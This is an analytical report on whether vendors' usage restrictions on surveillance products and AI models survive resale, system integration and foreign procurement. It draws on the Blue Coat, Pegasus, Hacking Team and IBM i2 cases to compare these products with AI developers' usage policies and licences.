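# Do vendor usage restrictions survive resale, integration and foreign procurement of AI systems?

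## What a usage restriction is and what it needs in order to work

Companies that sell surveillance equipment, cloud services and AI models usually forbid some uses of them. A usage restriction is any rule by which a vendor limits what people may do with its product, where they may use it, or who may have it. The vendor is the company that makes the product, which for an AI model is the developer. Vendors put most of these rules into contracts, but many products pass through several companies before reaching the final user, the organisation that operates the product. That organisation may never have dealt with the vendor.

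In 2010 and 2011, Syria's state telecommunications company received devices for monitoring web traffic made by Blue Coat Systems, a Californian manufacturer. US law required a licence for almost any export to Syria, and there was none. Blue Coat had sold the devices to Computerlinks FZCO, its distributor in Dubai, whose contract obliged it to follow US export rules and to name the end user on every order. According to the US Commerce Department's case in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Computerlinks FZCO* (2013), Computerlinks named Iraq's telecom ministry on two orders and an Afghan internet provider on a third, knowing each time that the goods were bound for Syria. In April 2011 it also gave technical support meant to help the Syrian operator watch individual users and stop them getting round censorship. Computerlinks settled for $2.8 million, which was twice the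 value of the goods and the legal maximum (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013). Requiring the distributor to name the end user was a sensible safeguard, but Blue Coat relied on the distributor alone to do so truthfully.

### Where the rules are written

A vendor can state a restriction in the licence, which permits use of the product on certain conditions, or in an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the contract or licence incorporates. Export law adds the end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use an exported product and for what, and the export licence, a government's permission to ship it. Dual-use products, which have both civilian and military or security uses, often need an export licence.

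The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which extracts data from smartphones, and licenses it to state agencies. According to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023), customers may use it only for the "legitimate and lawful prevention and investigation of terrorism and serious crimes". They may not use it against officials of foreign governments or target people for their political opinions. NSO's definition of serious crimes includes violence, trafficking, organised crime and financial crime, so a government that wants to watch a critic can open a fraud case. Israel's defence export agency must also license each sale of Pegasus, and NSO reports that the agency has turned down several of its applications.

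Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a much longer list in its *Usage Policy*. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, bars users from using Claude to "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent". It gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples, and separately bars selecting content for a government to censor. Anthropic reserves the right to agree different limits with certain government customers. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found that the restrictions differed substantially in strictness and detail. A company that builds several developers' models into one product therefore takes on several lists of restrictions, which may differ.

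With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the vendor has to rely almost entirely on the licence to restrict use. Some licences contain "behavioural-use clauses", which make permission depend on what the user does with the model. *Position* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traces these licences to a 2018 proposal. The language models BLOOM and Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion later adopted them, and by the end of 2023 about 40,000 repositories had done so. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found them on 12.1% of the almost 650,000 licensed models on the hosting site Hugging Face, or nearly 80,000 models.

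### Why a contract stops at its parties

The basic obstacle is privity of contract, the rule that only the parties to a contract owe duties under it. The law firm Stimmel Law explains that contracting is voluntary, so two parties cannot bind a third who never agreed. A company can transfer the benefit of a contract to someone else, but it cannot transfer the burden in the same way. Suppose a vendor's contract with a distributor forbids use for censorship, and the distributor sells to a ministry under a contract with no such clause. The ministry then breaks no promise by censoring. The vendor usually has no contract claim against the ministry, though it may have one against the distributor if the distributor promised anything about its own sales.

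Privity also stops the people a restriction protects from enforcing it. At common law, Stimmel Law notes, a third party generally cannot enforce a contract, even one made specifically for that person's benefit. A journalist whose phone a police force hacks in breach of NSO's terms is not a party to those terms, so it is up to NSO to enforce them.

One way round this is to sue in tort (for a civil wrong that does not depend on any agreement). According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, someone who intentionally interferes with other people's contract can be sued this way. The vendor might be able to sue a buyer who schemes with a reseller to deceive it, but this is little use against a police force that bought in good faith and never saw the clause.

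Copyright could also enforce usage restrictions, at least in principle, because it binds people who never agreed to the contract. Someone who copies software outside the terms of its licence may have no permission to copy it at all. Most licences with behavioural-use clauses rest on both copyright and contract, and the remedies are a court order to stop using the material and money damages (McDuff et al., 2024). Whether the copyright basis holds for AI models is disputed. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that many of these terms are or should be enforceable. They object that the terms chill honest research, restrain competition and create "quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". They accept that developers would have even fewer tools against harmful misuse if the terms were unenforceable, and would leave it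 to legislatures to separate good uses from bad. They advise policymakers not to take the terms at face value until courts have tested them.

Vendors usually deal with privity through a flow-down clause, which requires a buyer to impose the same terms on its own customers. Each resale then creates a new contract containing the same rule. "Copyleft" terms in open-source software work in a similar way, requiring anyone who reuses the code to keep the original conditions on it. With a flow-down clause, the vendor still has no contract with a company three sales away, but it can act against its direct customer, which can act against the next one, and so on. If one reseller leaves the clause out, nobody further down is bound by it.

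How far a customer is responsible for its users' conduct depends on the clause's wording. Under Anthropic (2024), the terms for customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud platform Vertex AI, the customer had to use "reasonable efforts" to make its own customers and end users comply. A customer that publishes the rules and takes sensible steps has met that obligation, even if a user then breaks them. Later terms are firmer. Under Anthropic's terms for sales to US agencies through Carahsoft, a government reseller, "Customer and its Users" may use the service only in compliance with the Usage Policy. Anthropic's terms for schools have the same wording, which gives Anthropic a stronger argument that the customer is also responsible for a user's breach.

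The Usage Policy is written to cover people who reach Claude through authorised resellers and end users of products that contain Claude. That wording alone does not make them parties to a contract. For the restrictions to work, these people must accept the policy or the customer must be responsible for their use. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* partly address this by requiring customers on its workplace plans to tell their users that the policy applies.

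### The path from vendor to operating unit

A typical government purchase involves five parties. The vendor sells or licenses the product to a reseller, which sells it on, often repackaged. An integrator builds it into a larger system with other vendors' products. A ministry or procurement office signs the contract for that system, and an operating unit, perhaps a police intelligence desk, uses it every day. Some sales skip a step and others add several. Resellers, brokers and integrators are collectively called intermediaries.

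Information about the final user has to travel up this path while the product travels down, and anyone along it can change what they pass on. Another Bureau of Industry and Security document shows that in the first Syrian order, a buyer called Albuni gave the false Iraqi destination, which reached Blue Coat through a regional reseller and then Computerlinks. Terms can also get lost inside the government, without anyone lying. The officials who sign are rarely the officers who operate the system, and an officer can easily use a tool for years without seeing its acceptable-use policy.

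### Four questions to ask of any restriction

*Legal reach* is whether the vendor still has a right to act. NSO's standard agreements allow it to suspend or end a customer's use over human-rights abuses, so its reach is good on paper. Blue Coat's contract gave it rights against Computerlinks but, so far as the Commerce Department's documents show, against nobody closer to Syria in the supply chain. The US government, by contrast, could penalise a company in Dubai for where it sent the goods, because US export rules attach to the goods.

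To enforce a usage restriction, the vendor must be able to learn of a breach, and the evidence on this *visibility* is discouraging. According to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021), the company has "no visibility into its usage" of Pegasus and has to ask the customer for its logs when it investigates. The contract obliges the customer to hand them over, and NSO's policy is to suspend any customer that refuses, but someone must first raise a suspicion. Vendor audits and end-use checks, in which a government inspects whether the stated use and user are real, are meant to fill this gap. For AI models, visibility depends on the channel, the route by which a model reaches its users, such as the developer's own interface, a cloud platform or downloadable weights. Downloaded models are the hardest to monitor. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence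 to model licences "severely lacking" in their 2025 paper, since a scanner can detect that a project contains a licensed model but not what anyone does with it.

A usage restriction depends on the vendor's *willingness* to enforce it. Vendors' own accounts deserve the most suspicion on this point, because the customer in breach is also a source of income. NSO estimated in 2021 that ending contracts over misuse and human-rights concerns had cost it more than $100 million in revenue. If the figure is right, it shows that a vendor will sometimes give up revenue to enforce its rules, but also how much revenue a vendor can keep by not enforcing them. Civil society groups put little trust in such reports. After NSO released a new report in January 2026, they complained that spyware makers use diplomatic initiatives to whitewash their reputations, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking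 diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

A vendor's strongest measure is usually a cut-off, which ends or disables the customer's access, licence, updates or support. Whether that stops the use depends on what the customer needs from the vendor to keep going. Anthropic can throttle, suspend or close an account, and a customer who relies on that account loses the model, but a downloaded model keeps running whatever its developer does. The penalty against Computerlinks came almost two years after the last shipment. The settlement consisted of money, three outside audits and a threat to the company's export privileges, and it did not remove any devices from Syria.

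A restriction can work without passing all four tests, because some users obey rules that nobody enforces. McDuff and colleagues (2024) argue this about corporations, whose legal teams are responsible for keeping them within the agreements they sign. That is plausible for a large company that signed the licence and has a reputation to lose. But they don't measure the effect, and it seems unlikely to restrain a security service that wants the forbidden use and knows the vendor cannot detect it.

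### What surveillance products can show about AI models

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for secretly breaking into phones and computers, and Pegasus is the best-known example. A safe city is a package of cameras, analytics and command centres that companies sell to cities and police forces. Dual-use exports are a wider class that includes Blue Coat's devices, because equipment that filters an office network can also censor a country's. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and the same model can draft letters and sort a police force's intercepted messages.

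The three older markets are useful evidence because their vendors have been in the position AI developers are in now. Governments are among the buyers, sales often go through intermediaries, and the vendor earns money from the customer it is supposed to police. Regulators' orders and company reports also document failures in these markets going back more than a decade. Few contracts between AI developers and governments are old enough, or public enough, to have left a comparable record.

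The comparison is weakest where it depends on who runs the product. Customers operate Blue Coat's devices and Pegasus themselves, whereas a developer that hosts a model on its own computers can read requests, refuse some of them and close an account the same day. The older cases are therefore probably too pessimistic about visibility and effect for hosted models. They may be too optimistic for open-weight models, because people can copy the files without going through a distributor or giving a false destination. Legal reach and willingness depend much less on the technology, so the older cases should apply fairly directly there.

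## Resale: how restrictions are lost between vendor and final user

In a resale, information about the final user and the vendor's rules usually passes through a company that earns nothing unless the sale happens. One organisation may sign the licence, another certify the end use and a third support the product once it is running.

### One resale, step by step

In July 2015 hackers broke into Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold governments spyware called Remote Control System, and its emails and contracts became public. These records cover a sale to South Korea from the first contact to the support requests. *What We Know About the South Korea NIS's Use* (2015), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, reconstructs the sale.

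A South Korean company called Nanatech approached Hacking Team in August 2010 on behalf of a customer. Hacking Team pressed for the customer's identity, and in November Nanatech answered that the customer was an army research team, adding "I think you don't have to worry about it." Hacking Team apparently accepted this answer. A year later Nanatech called the customer the "5163 Army Division", reportedly a code name for the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's main intelligence agency. The postal address Nanatech supplied was the agency's own.

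The difference mattered because the agency's work includes domestic security, and in 2005 the authorities had arrested one of its former deputy chiefs for illegal wiretapping. A vendor that knew who was buying could have found that out before signing.

Two representatives of the customer visited Milan in November 2011, and one of them signed the licence agreement. The "Division" then certified that it had accepted delivery. The price of €390,000 covered monitoring ten targets at once and a year's maintenance. Hacking Team therefore had a direct agreement with the final user, but could not enforce its terms because it had the wrong name for that user.

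Hacking Team also supported the customer directly. The customer sent it requests, including several in 2012 for call recording on the South Korean editions of Samsung phones, and a Hacking Team employee visited in March 2014. Hacking Team's servers hosted the attacks and logged which phones opened the links. An AI developer that hosts its own model has a similar connection to its users, unless someone is reselling access without permission. Despite its direct contact with the customer, Hacking Team still listed the buyer as the South Korean army. Citizen Lab cautions that the files do not prove misuse, and the agency told a parliamentary committee that it had used the product for counterespionage and to track North Korean arms deals. As far as the files show, Hacking Team received a signature and an address, but nobody there looked the address up.

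### Brokers, resellers and partners

Nanatech belongs to a trade that outsiders know mostly through leaks. To describe it in *Mythical Beasts*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) held roundtables and one-to-one interviews in autumn 2025. They spoke with executives of hacking and vulnerability-research firms, security researchers, and people who had brought buyers and sellers together. They also reviewed academic, policy and press reports.

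The interviewees are anonymous, so nobody can check their accounts, and some of them make a living from the trade. The published examples come largely from leaks and investigations, which tend to cover sales that went wrong. The study is therefore a good guide to how intermediaries work, but not to how often a resale breaks a rule.

In the study, a *broker* usually deals in a single component, such as an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in), and sells it to a government or another broker. A *reseller* obtains the rights to a whole product, may rebrand or modify it, and often adds training and technical support. The industry uses *partner* for both and for much else.

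Brokers and resellers can be independent or belong to the vendor. According to the Atlantic Council study, the spyware company Quadream set up its own reseller, InReach Technologies, in 2017 to promote its products outside Israel and get around EU export rules. Roberts and her co-authors could not tell whether vendor-owned resellers spread spyware any differently from independent ones. The distinction should matter a lot for usage restrictions, since a vendor that owns its reseller can hardly claim that the reseller deceived it.

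Some third countries also have permissive laws that make it easy to move such products onward. The authors do not discuss policy towards these countries, though several of their examples depend on them. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from the Intellexa group, which makes the Predator spyware, through at least two intermediaries. Intellexa's own reseller, Passitora, sold to Toru Group, a Swiss broker operating out of the British Virgin Islands.

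Each of these companies adds a markup, which roundtable participants put at 10 to 15 per cent per onward sale for an exploit. At that rate, a $1 million exploit would cost between $1.33 million and $1.52 million after three sales. The markup on a finished product can be much larger in absolute terms. MATIC, for example, added nearly $1.5 million when it sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau. The authors think such markups put the best tools out of reach of smaller states, but this limits access by budget and not by how buyers behave.

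Resale also hides information from the buyer. Ten resellers handled Pegasus sales to government buyers in Mexico, and intermediaries there wrote vague and misleading contracts that concealed both the product and its original vendor. An official who reads such a contract has no way to know that the vendor has an acceptable-use policy, and so cannot follow it.

The study is less convincing about vendors losing control of old versions. It cites the head of Memento Labs, Hacking Team's successor, who said that a client had misused outdated variants of the company's malware. The study treats this as a sign of what happens once resellers are involved, but a client can misuse old software without a reseller.

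### Blue Coat: sold to Iraq, found in Syria

Blue Coat asked who its customers were, but its Dubai distributor, Computerlinks, gave false answers. A later US order against the Syrian buyers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Aiman Ammar, Rashid Albuni, Engineering Construction & Contracting Co*, covers the same sales from the buyers' side.

Albuni, the buyer who supplied the false Iraqi destination, managed a Damascus company and asked for prices in August 2010. Computerlinks placed the first order on 29 October and by 15 December, less than seven weeks later, had directed the eight devices onward for shipment to Syria. To evade the embargo, the buyers needed a false name and some extra invoices.

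Three more orders followed, for a total of 22 devices. The last, in June 2011, was in the name of a Turkish marine company. The first order listed Albuni's personal email address as the contact for Iraq's telecom ministry. A single call from Blue Coat to the ministry would probably have exposed the lie.

Brocade, another American manufacturer, had the same experience with the same buyers. When it asked about the end user before approving an order in April 2011, it was told the equipment was for a company in Egypt. The equipment reached Syria the following month.

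Blue Coat had also handed over first- and second-level technical support, which might have brought it into contact with the real user. It certified Computerlinks to provide this support three months before the first order, according to TradeArabia's *Blue Coat picks Computerlinks as partner* (2010). The Syrian operator's request for help in April 2011 therefore went to Computerlinks, which already knew where the devices were.

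Activists uncovered the sales. The website Reflets.info wrote about Blue Coat devices in Syria in August 2011, and in October the group Telecomix published 54 gigabytes of what it said were the devices' logs. *Behind Blue Coat* (Dalek and Senft, 2011) recounts the company's response. Blue Coat first denied any sale, and its spokesman cited the rule as evidence: "we do not allow our partners to sell to embargoed countries." On 29 October it acknowledged that 13 devices shipped through Dubai for Iraq had ended up in Syria. It also admitted that the devices had been communicating with its servers, but said it did not monitor where such messages came from. Dalek and Senft then found Blue Coat equipment at four more addresses belonging to the Syrian state operator.

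So the company had a way to spot the diversion and had not used it. After the discovery it acted. Blue Coat said that the devices could no longer use its cloud service or run its database of website categories, though it had no "kill switch" to disable them. Dalek and Senft tested this claim over three weeks in July 2012 by setting up three groups of new websites, all offering ways around censorship.

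The researchers submitted one group of sites to Blue Coat, which classed them as censorship-avoidance tools within a day. Syrian censors normally block such tools, but the sites were still open from Syria five days later, so the Syrian devices had probably not received the update. The researchers visited a second group only through a Syrian connection. Two weeks later Blue Coat had not classified any of these sites, which suggests that the devices were no longer reporting back to the company. They left the remaining sites untouched as a control. The researchers call the results suggestive but not definitive, partly because the Syrian connection they used may not have blocked censorship-avoidance tools consistently.

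More devices may have reached Syria later. In May 2013, a month after the Computerlinks penalty, Telecomix reported 34 Blue Coat devices in use by Syrian operators, according to Coker and Valentino-Devries (2013). US investigators had counted 19 in the case that led to the penalty. Telecomix thought the 34 were recent installations, but its data did not show when or how the operators had bought them. Blue Coat said it blocked Syrian addresses from its update servers and would look into the report.

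According to Export Law Blog, the $2.8 million penalty on Computerlinks was among the highest the agency had ever imposed. The Syrian buyers and their companies were penalised $7 million, but most of that was suspended. They had to pay only $250,000, about a seventh of the value of the goods, in four instalments. They also lost the right to take part in US exports for a set period.

Neither order penalised Blue Coat. The sanctions scholar George Lopez had predicted this in Mother Jones' *After MoJo Investigation, US Company Admits Its Technology Used in Syria* (2011), saying that if the company had obtained a promise from its customer not to pass the goods on, and could produce it, it had no liability beyond the original sale. A no-transfer clause can thus protect the vendor legally even when the goods go where the clause forbids. The usage restriction did not keep the devices out of Syria,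 but it led to a case against the distributor and, probably, an end to updates.

### Pegasus in Ghana: a certificate and a private house

Ghana's purchase of Pegasus went wrong for other reasons. The vendor's paperwork named a real public body in the right country but was a poor guide to who had the system. The details come from a criminal trial in the High Court of Justice, Accra, *The Republic vrs Eugene Baffoe Bonnie* (2020).

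On 17 December 2015 William Tevie, director-general of Ghana's telecoms regulator, the National Communications Authority, signed an $8 million contract with a local company, Infralocks Development Ltd. Infralocks was to act as a reseller for NSO Group, and a separate agreement covered its dealings with NSO. An intermediary, Aggura, was due $100,000 for introducing Infralocks.

The regulator paid Infralocks $4 million in March 2016. Infralocks sent NSO $1 million as a first instalment and was due to pay another $3 million once the final user had confirmed delivery and NSO had installed the system. Infralocks had tried to send the $3 million at the start, but its bank asked for documents required by Ghana's foreign exchange law, and the transfer was reduced to $1 million.

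Tevie also signed the end-user certificate, which stated that the regulator was the end user and that the system was for its sole use. But the air waybill named the National Security Adviser and the reseller's managing director as the recipients. An official from the regulator testified that six Israelis had installed the equipment in the house of a man named Baba Kamara. It stayed there until investigators had it retrieved, and the national security secretariat had no record of owning it.

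Salifu Osman, then deputy national security coordinator, told the court that NSO wanted an independent institution like the telecoms regulator to host the phone-hacking equipment. That could explain why the regulator certified that it was the system's user. Osman was a defendant, and the judge rejected his related claim that the regulator had been acting for the security secretariat. If he was right about NSO, the certificate gave the vendor the answer it preferred. The contract also made NSO responsible for installation, so its staff, or people working for it, very likely saw that the regulator's new system was in someone's home.

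In May 2020 the court convicted Tevie, Osman and Eugene Baffoe-Bonnie, who had chaired the regulator's board, of offences including wilfully causing financial loss to the state and breaking procurement law. The judge found that Baffoe-Bonnie had pocketed $200,000 and sentenced him to terms of up to six years. The other two received terms of up to five. The judge acquitted the reseller's managing director, reasoning that a businessman had no duty to ask whether the regulator had followed its internal procedures.

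The certificate did matter at the trial. When Tevie claimed that the equipment belonged to the security secretariat and so fell outside the procurement rules, the judge held him to what he had signed. But none of the charges concerned surveillance or NSO's terms of use. The judge saw no sign that the system had been of any use to Ghana, and he did not attribute this to NSO's restrictions.

### Hacking Team and RCS Lab: when the vendor knows

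In the Blue Coat case and Hacking Team's South Korean sale, resellers appear to have misled the vendor. But Hacking Team's other business suggests that a vendor may be quite comfortable with what its reseller is doing.

The Italian company RCS Lab resold Hacking Team's Remote Control System, whose initials match its name only by coincidence. Roberts and colleagues say that from as early as 2012 it helped to sell the product to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. The news site Security Affairs, citing leaked documents, gives a longer list of military and intelligence customers that adds Chile, Mongolia, Vietnam and Myanmar. The evidence is weakest for Pakistan. Leaked emails show Pakistani contractors discussing the product with Hacking Team from 2011 to May 2015, but according to Dawn's *Hacking Team hacked*, many of the exchanges break off or move to phone calls,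 and it is unclear whether any agency there was using it.

Hacking Team had a reseller in Bangladesh but did some of the selling itself. The Intercept (2015) found in the leaked emails that a Hacking Team representative went to Dhaka in May 2015 to demonstrate the product at the headquarters of the Rapid Action Battalion, a paramilitary force that Human Rights Watch had described as a "death squad". A false certificate could not have misled Hacking Team about the buyer, because its own employee was there. Whatever conditions of use came with the product, they did not stop the company from offering it to that force.

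Hacking Team's customer records were no clearer for Germany than they had been for South Korea. One apparent German customer, Intech Solutions, was a reseller that probably served Luxembourg's secret service and the Iraqi government, according to Security Affairs' *Deep dive into attribution trove of Hacking Team*. Anyone who judged the risk by the listed country would have assessed Germany rather than Luxembourg or Iraq.

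In 2022 the security company Lookout found that RCS Lab had gone from reselling spyware to making and selling its own, called Hermit. The main text of the Atlantic Council study describes Hermit as a Hacking Team product that RCS Lab resold, but a footnote gives Lookout's version, which is better supported. Hacking Team's usage terms, however strict, could cover only Hacking Team's product. RCS Lab could sell Hermit on its own terms to the government contacts it had made as a reseller.

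### Did certificates and licences catch anyone?

End-user certificates still have some value. Under the US licensing rule, each of Computerlinks' false declarations was evidence of an offence, and investigators could compare the declarations with shipping papers and bank transfers from Syria. Tevie's defence in Accra failed because of his certificate. In the South Korean sale, the address on the order helped outsiders identify the intelligence service.

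In all of these cases, though, the document helped after someone else had found the problem. Activists exposed the Syrian devices, and hackers exposed Hacking Team's customers. The Ghanaian case was about missing public money. No vendor in these cases compared a certificate with the facts and stopped a shipment.

Bad resales that the paperwork prevents would be hard to find, because they lead to no scandal or court file. A reseller may give up when a vendor asks for a certificate, or a buyer may never apply because it expects a refusal. The known cases are therefore a biased sample and cannot show what share of bad resales the paperwork prevents. They do show that a buyer willing to lie can get past the paperwork quickly, at least when nobody contacts the declared user. Government inspectors could check the declaration on site, but only if they choose that shipment.

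Vendors also have little legal reason to track their products after a sale. Coker and Valentino-Devries point out that once a company has legally sold goods to an exporter, it has no obligation to track where they end up. Blue Coat's servers were already receiving messages from Syria, so tracking would have taken very little effort.

### Know your vendor, or know your customer

Roberts and colleagues propose "Know Your Vendor" rules, under which a broker or reseller bidding for a government's cyber contracts would have to disclose its suppliers, investors, subcontractors and parent companies. One US defence purchasing directive already requires the names and locations of intermediaries, but not those of their owners or investors. They want the United States and Britain to change their procurement rules to close such gaps.

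This rule would help an honest purchasing office avoid contracts like the Mexican ones, in which the buyer could not tell whose product it was getting. It would have done little in the Syrian case, because Blue Coat knew its distributor but not the true customer. The rule also depends on the buying government wanting to know, and in Ghana the officials who signed were hiding the deal from their own board.

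The study next proposes better company registers, which would list owners, directors, former names and the places where a company has a licence to operate, and might later include links to known spyware makers. Such registers could reveal that a vendor controls a reseller like InReach. They might also have helped with the Syrian buyers, two of whose companies shared a post office box in Damascus. But the companies that most need exposing can register where they have to disclose less, and the United States has no national register, only state ones.

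The paper also suggests certifying brokers and resellers that have a record of accurate disclosure, assess the human-rights impact of their work and cooperate with government inquiries. In return, these firms would get faster licences for low-risk deals and a better chance of winning government contracts. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which already holds the records of export violations, would run the scheme. It would be voluntary, so the worst firms would stay out. Its main value for usage restrictions may be indirect, since a vendor that resells only through certified firms could at least hold responsible a firm with something to lose.

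All three measures focus on suppliers and owners further up the chain. After the Computerlinks penalty, the digital rights group EFF (2013) argued that vendors should identify the actual final buyer, however many middlemen are involved. That fits the known failures better, provided vendors do more than ask the reseller, because Blue Coat, Brocade and Hacking Team all asked. A vendor would have to contact the declared user through an address it had found independently, and check again when the first support request or status message arrived. Even this would not have stopped the Ghanaian sale, because the declared user would have confirmed everything.

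## Integration: restricted components inside safe-city and police systems

A resold product usually reaches its buyer whole, but an integrator combines it with other companies' products. The finished system may then be able to do something the vendor forbids that the product could not do alone. Even a vendor that contacted the declared user and got an honest answer might learn nothing about the larger system.

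Component makers lose control over how their parts are used for three reasons. Many deal only with the integrator or its wholesaler, so they have no agreement with the police force that ends up with the product. Some make general-purpose parts, such as processors, which have no forbidden use of their own. And an integrator that has worked with a part for years can learn to build a substitute, which the maker's rules do not cover. Better contracts can help with the first problem, but they cannot stop an integrator from replacing the part.

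### How a safe-city system goes together

Cameras record the street, hard drives store the footage, and servers with specialised chips process it. Video-management software collects the feeds, often from several makers' cameras, so operators can watch and search them on one screen. Analytics software does the more sensitive work of recognising faces and number plates, or matching people to police files, travel records and phone data. Its results go to a command centre, where officers receive alerts and decide whom to stop. A city, a ministry or a lender pays for the system, and may choose the lead supplier without checking who made each part.

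*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, found that police bureaus are the main buyers of these systems in Tibet, the Uyghur region (Xinjiang), Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and that they rely largely on domestic distributors, especially China's three largest telecoms companies. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records. A foreign company whose part goes into such a system will often have a Chinese telecoms company between itself and the police.

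The German engineering group Bosch sold Iran about 8,000 cameras between 2016 and 2018, when the nuclear agreement allowed Western firms to trade there. Iranian activists say the authorities use them at busy junctions to watch for women who take off their headscarves (Luyken, 2023, *Germany's engineering giant Bosch allegedly supplied surveillance tech used in protest crackdown*). Bosch denied that the cameras had facial recognition, but accepted that nothing prevented the Iranian state from running another company's software on the footage.

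The Danish company Milestone Systems makes XProtect, video-management software that works with cameras from many makers, including Bosch. Milestone told the German broadcaster ARD that it had sold its software to Iran until 2019 (Weinthal 2023, *Iran Bought Spy Tech From German, Chinese And Other Firms*). Iran also acquired FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition program, and has used it in a Tehran metro station. Forbidden Stories' *Eyes of Iran* revealed that purchase using leaked Russian and Iranian company data. These reports do not connect all three products to a single system, but they show that different companies can supply the cameras, the video-management software and the facial recognition. A camera maker can therefore truthfully deny that its product recognises faces, while a customer can add that ability later without telling the other suppliers.

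Bosch also said that it had no part in the traffic-monitoring project, did not know about its cameras' role in it, and had not sold directly to integrators or end customers in Iran. If so, it had no contract with them through which to restrict how the cameras were used. But records seen by ARD describe a 2017 seminar at a Tehran university where a senior Bosch employee covered topics including how to use facial recognition. Bosch denies that the seminar took place. If it did, the company had closer contact with possible users than its indirect sales suggest.

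### Chips in the Urumqi computing centre

The supercomputer at the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, in the capital of Xinjiang, entered the list of the world's fastest computers at number 221 in 2018, and new chips helped it reach number 135 in November 2019, according to a New York Times article of November 2020 reposted by Low (2020). The article also reported that Chinese security forces ran two data centres next door. Sugon, a Chinese manufacturer of high-performance computers, built the machine. In December 2020 members of the US Congress wrote to Intel about the Times's report that Intel processors helped to power a computer used for mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. They also accused Sugon of close ties to the Chinese military (Office of Rep. McGovern, *Letter to Intel CEO re XUAR Surveillance*, 2020).

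The American chipmaker Nvidia told the Times that it had given Sugon no technical assistance since a ban the year before. Intel, another American chipmaker, was still selling Sugon lower-end chips. It promised to limit or end its dealings with any customer it found using its products in human-rights abuses, according to the copy of the article in Technology Times. But Sugon built computers, and the security forces accused of violations used the finished machine and were not Intel's customers.

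Intel's Human Rights Principles, which the Turkistan Times quotes, are a little wider. They commit the company to restrict or end business when it learns of a concern that a partner is using its products "in connection with abuses of human rights". That could cover a company that builds a computer for the police. But the principles are a promise about Intel's own conduct, so they do not by themselves restrict buyers, and they apply only once Intel learns of the problem.

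The surveillance trade publication IPVM found at least eight Chinese police projects whose procurement documents required Nvidia and Intel chips for software that detects Uyghurs. Intel condemned the use, saying it had not known about it and did not always control where its chips ended up. Nvidia did not respond to IPVM, according to Campaign for Uyghurs' *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*. A chipmaker cannot track every processor, but these documents named the chips and their purpose. IPVM found the documents, so Intel presumably could have found them too, and it may not have looked very hard.

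*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that both chipmakers had worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems, until sanctions stopped them. Nvidia replied that it makes no surveillance systems or software and does not work with police in China. Both the finding and the reply can be true, because the police bought the finished systems from other companies. A restriction on surveillance would have had to bind the surveillance companies, which were the chipmakers' partners and knew what they were building.

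The problem has persisted despite sanctions. C4ADS (2026) found that Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025 refer to American and Taiwanese technology in data-centre projects across the region. China Telecom Xinjiang runs at least four data centres and serves military or intelligence agencies, although the United States has sanctioned its parent company. A rule about how a general-purpose part is used, whether the part is a chip or an AI model inside a defence contractor's platform, has to keep applying after another company builds the part into its own product.

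### IBM's i2 and the reseller that copied it

Police analysis software is a much easier case for a usage restriction, because its maker knows roughly what it is for. IBM bought one such program, i2, in 2011 and licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell it to China's police. Kang traced what followed through tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from Landasoft. According to The Independent's account of the investigation, the freelance journalist Yael Grauer obtained the leak, and reporters checked it against phone numbers and public records.

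According to AP, Landasoft sold i2 to police in Xinjiang for years and then began offering its own product. An engineer for the Xinjiang government saw Landasoft promote it at a closed exhibition in April 2015 as a way to detain extremists before they caused trouble. A Landasoft project manager acknowledged in an email that the new platform was based on i2, and AP concluded that Landasoft had copied the program. The company signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in the autumn of 2015.

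Its software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined police data into files on much of Xinjiang's population. In one week of 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the police detained most of them. The Xinjiang government told AP that it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has banned sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. By then Landasoft was marketing a replacement, so neither step affected it much. IBM also said it had no record of i2 being sold to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau and was not aware of any dealings between the bureau and Landasoft. This need not contradict the leaked emails, because IBM's records would show what it licensed to Landasoft, which made the onward sales itself.

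The Landasoft case differs from Blue Coat's in Syria because IBM had licensed its reseller specifically to supply the police, so selling to them broke no rule. A restriction would have had to specify which kinds of policing were prohibited, and AP reports no such term in the arrangement. Once Landasoft had its own version, IBM's contract could no longer restrict how it was used. A copyright claim might have, but it would have addressed the copying rather than the detentions. The Italian company RCS Lab similarly moved from reselling Hacking Team's spyware to making its own.

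The foreign software was only partly replaced. Engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government told AP that databases and server software from Oracle and Microsoft, and cloud software from VMware, were irreplaceable in places because they performed well and fitted the American-built systems already there. The police could therefore lose IBM as a supplier of analysis software and still depend on several other American companies, though none of these made the software that chose whom to detain.

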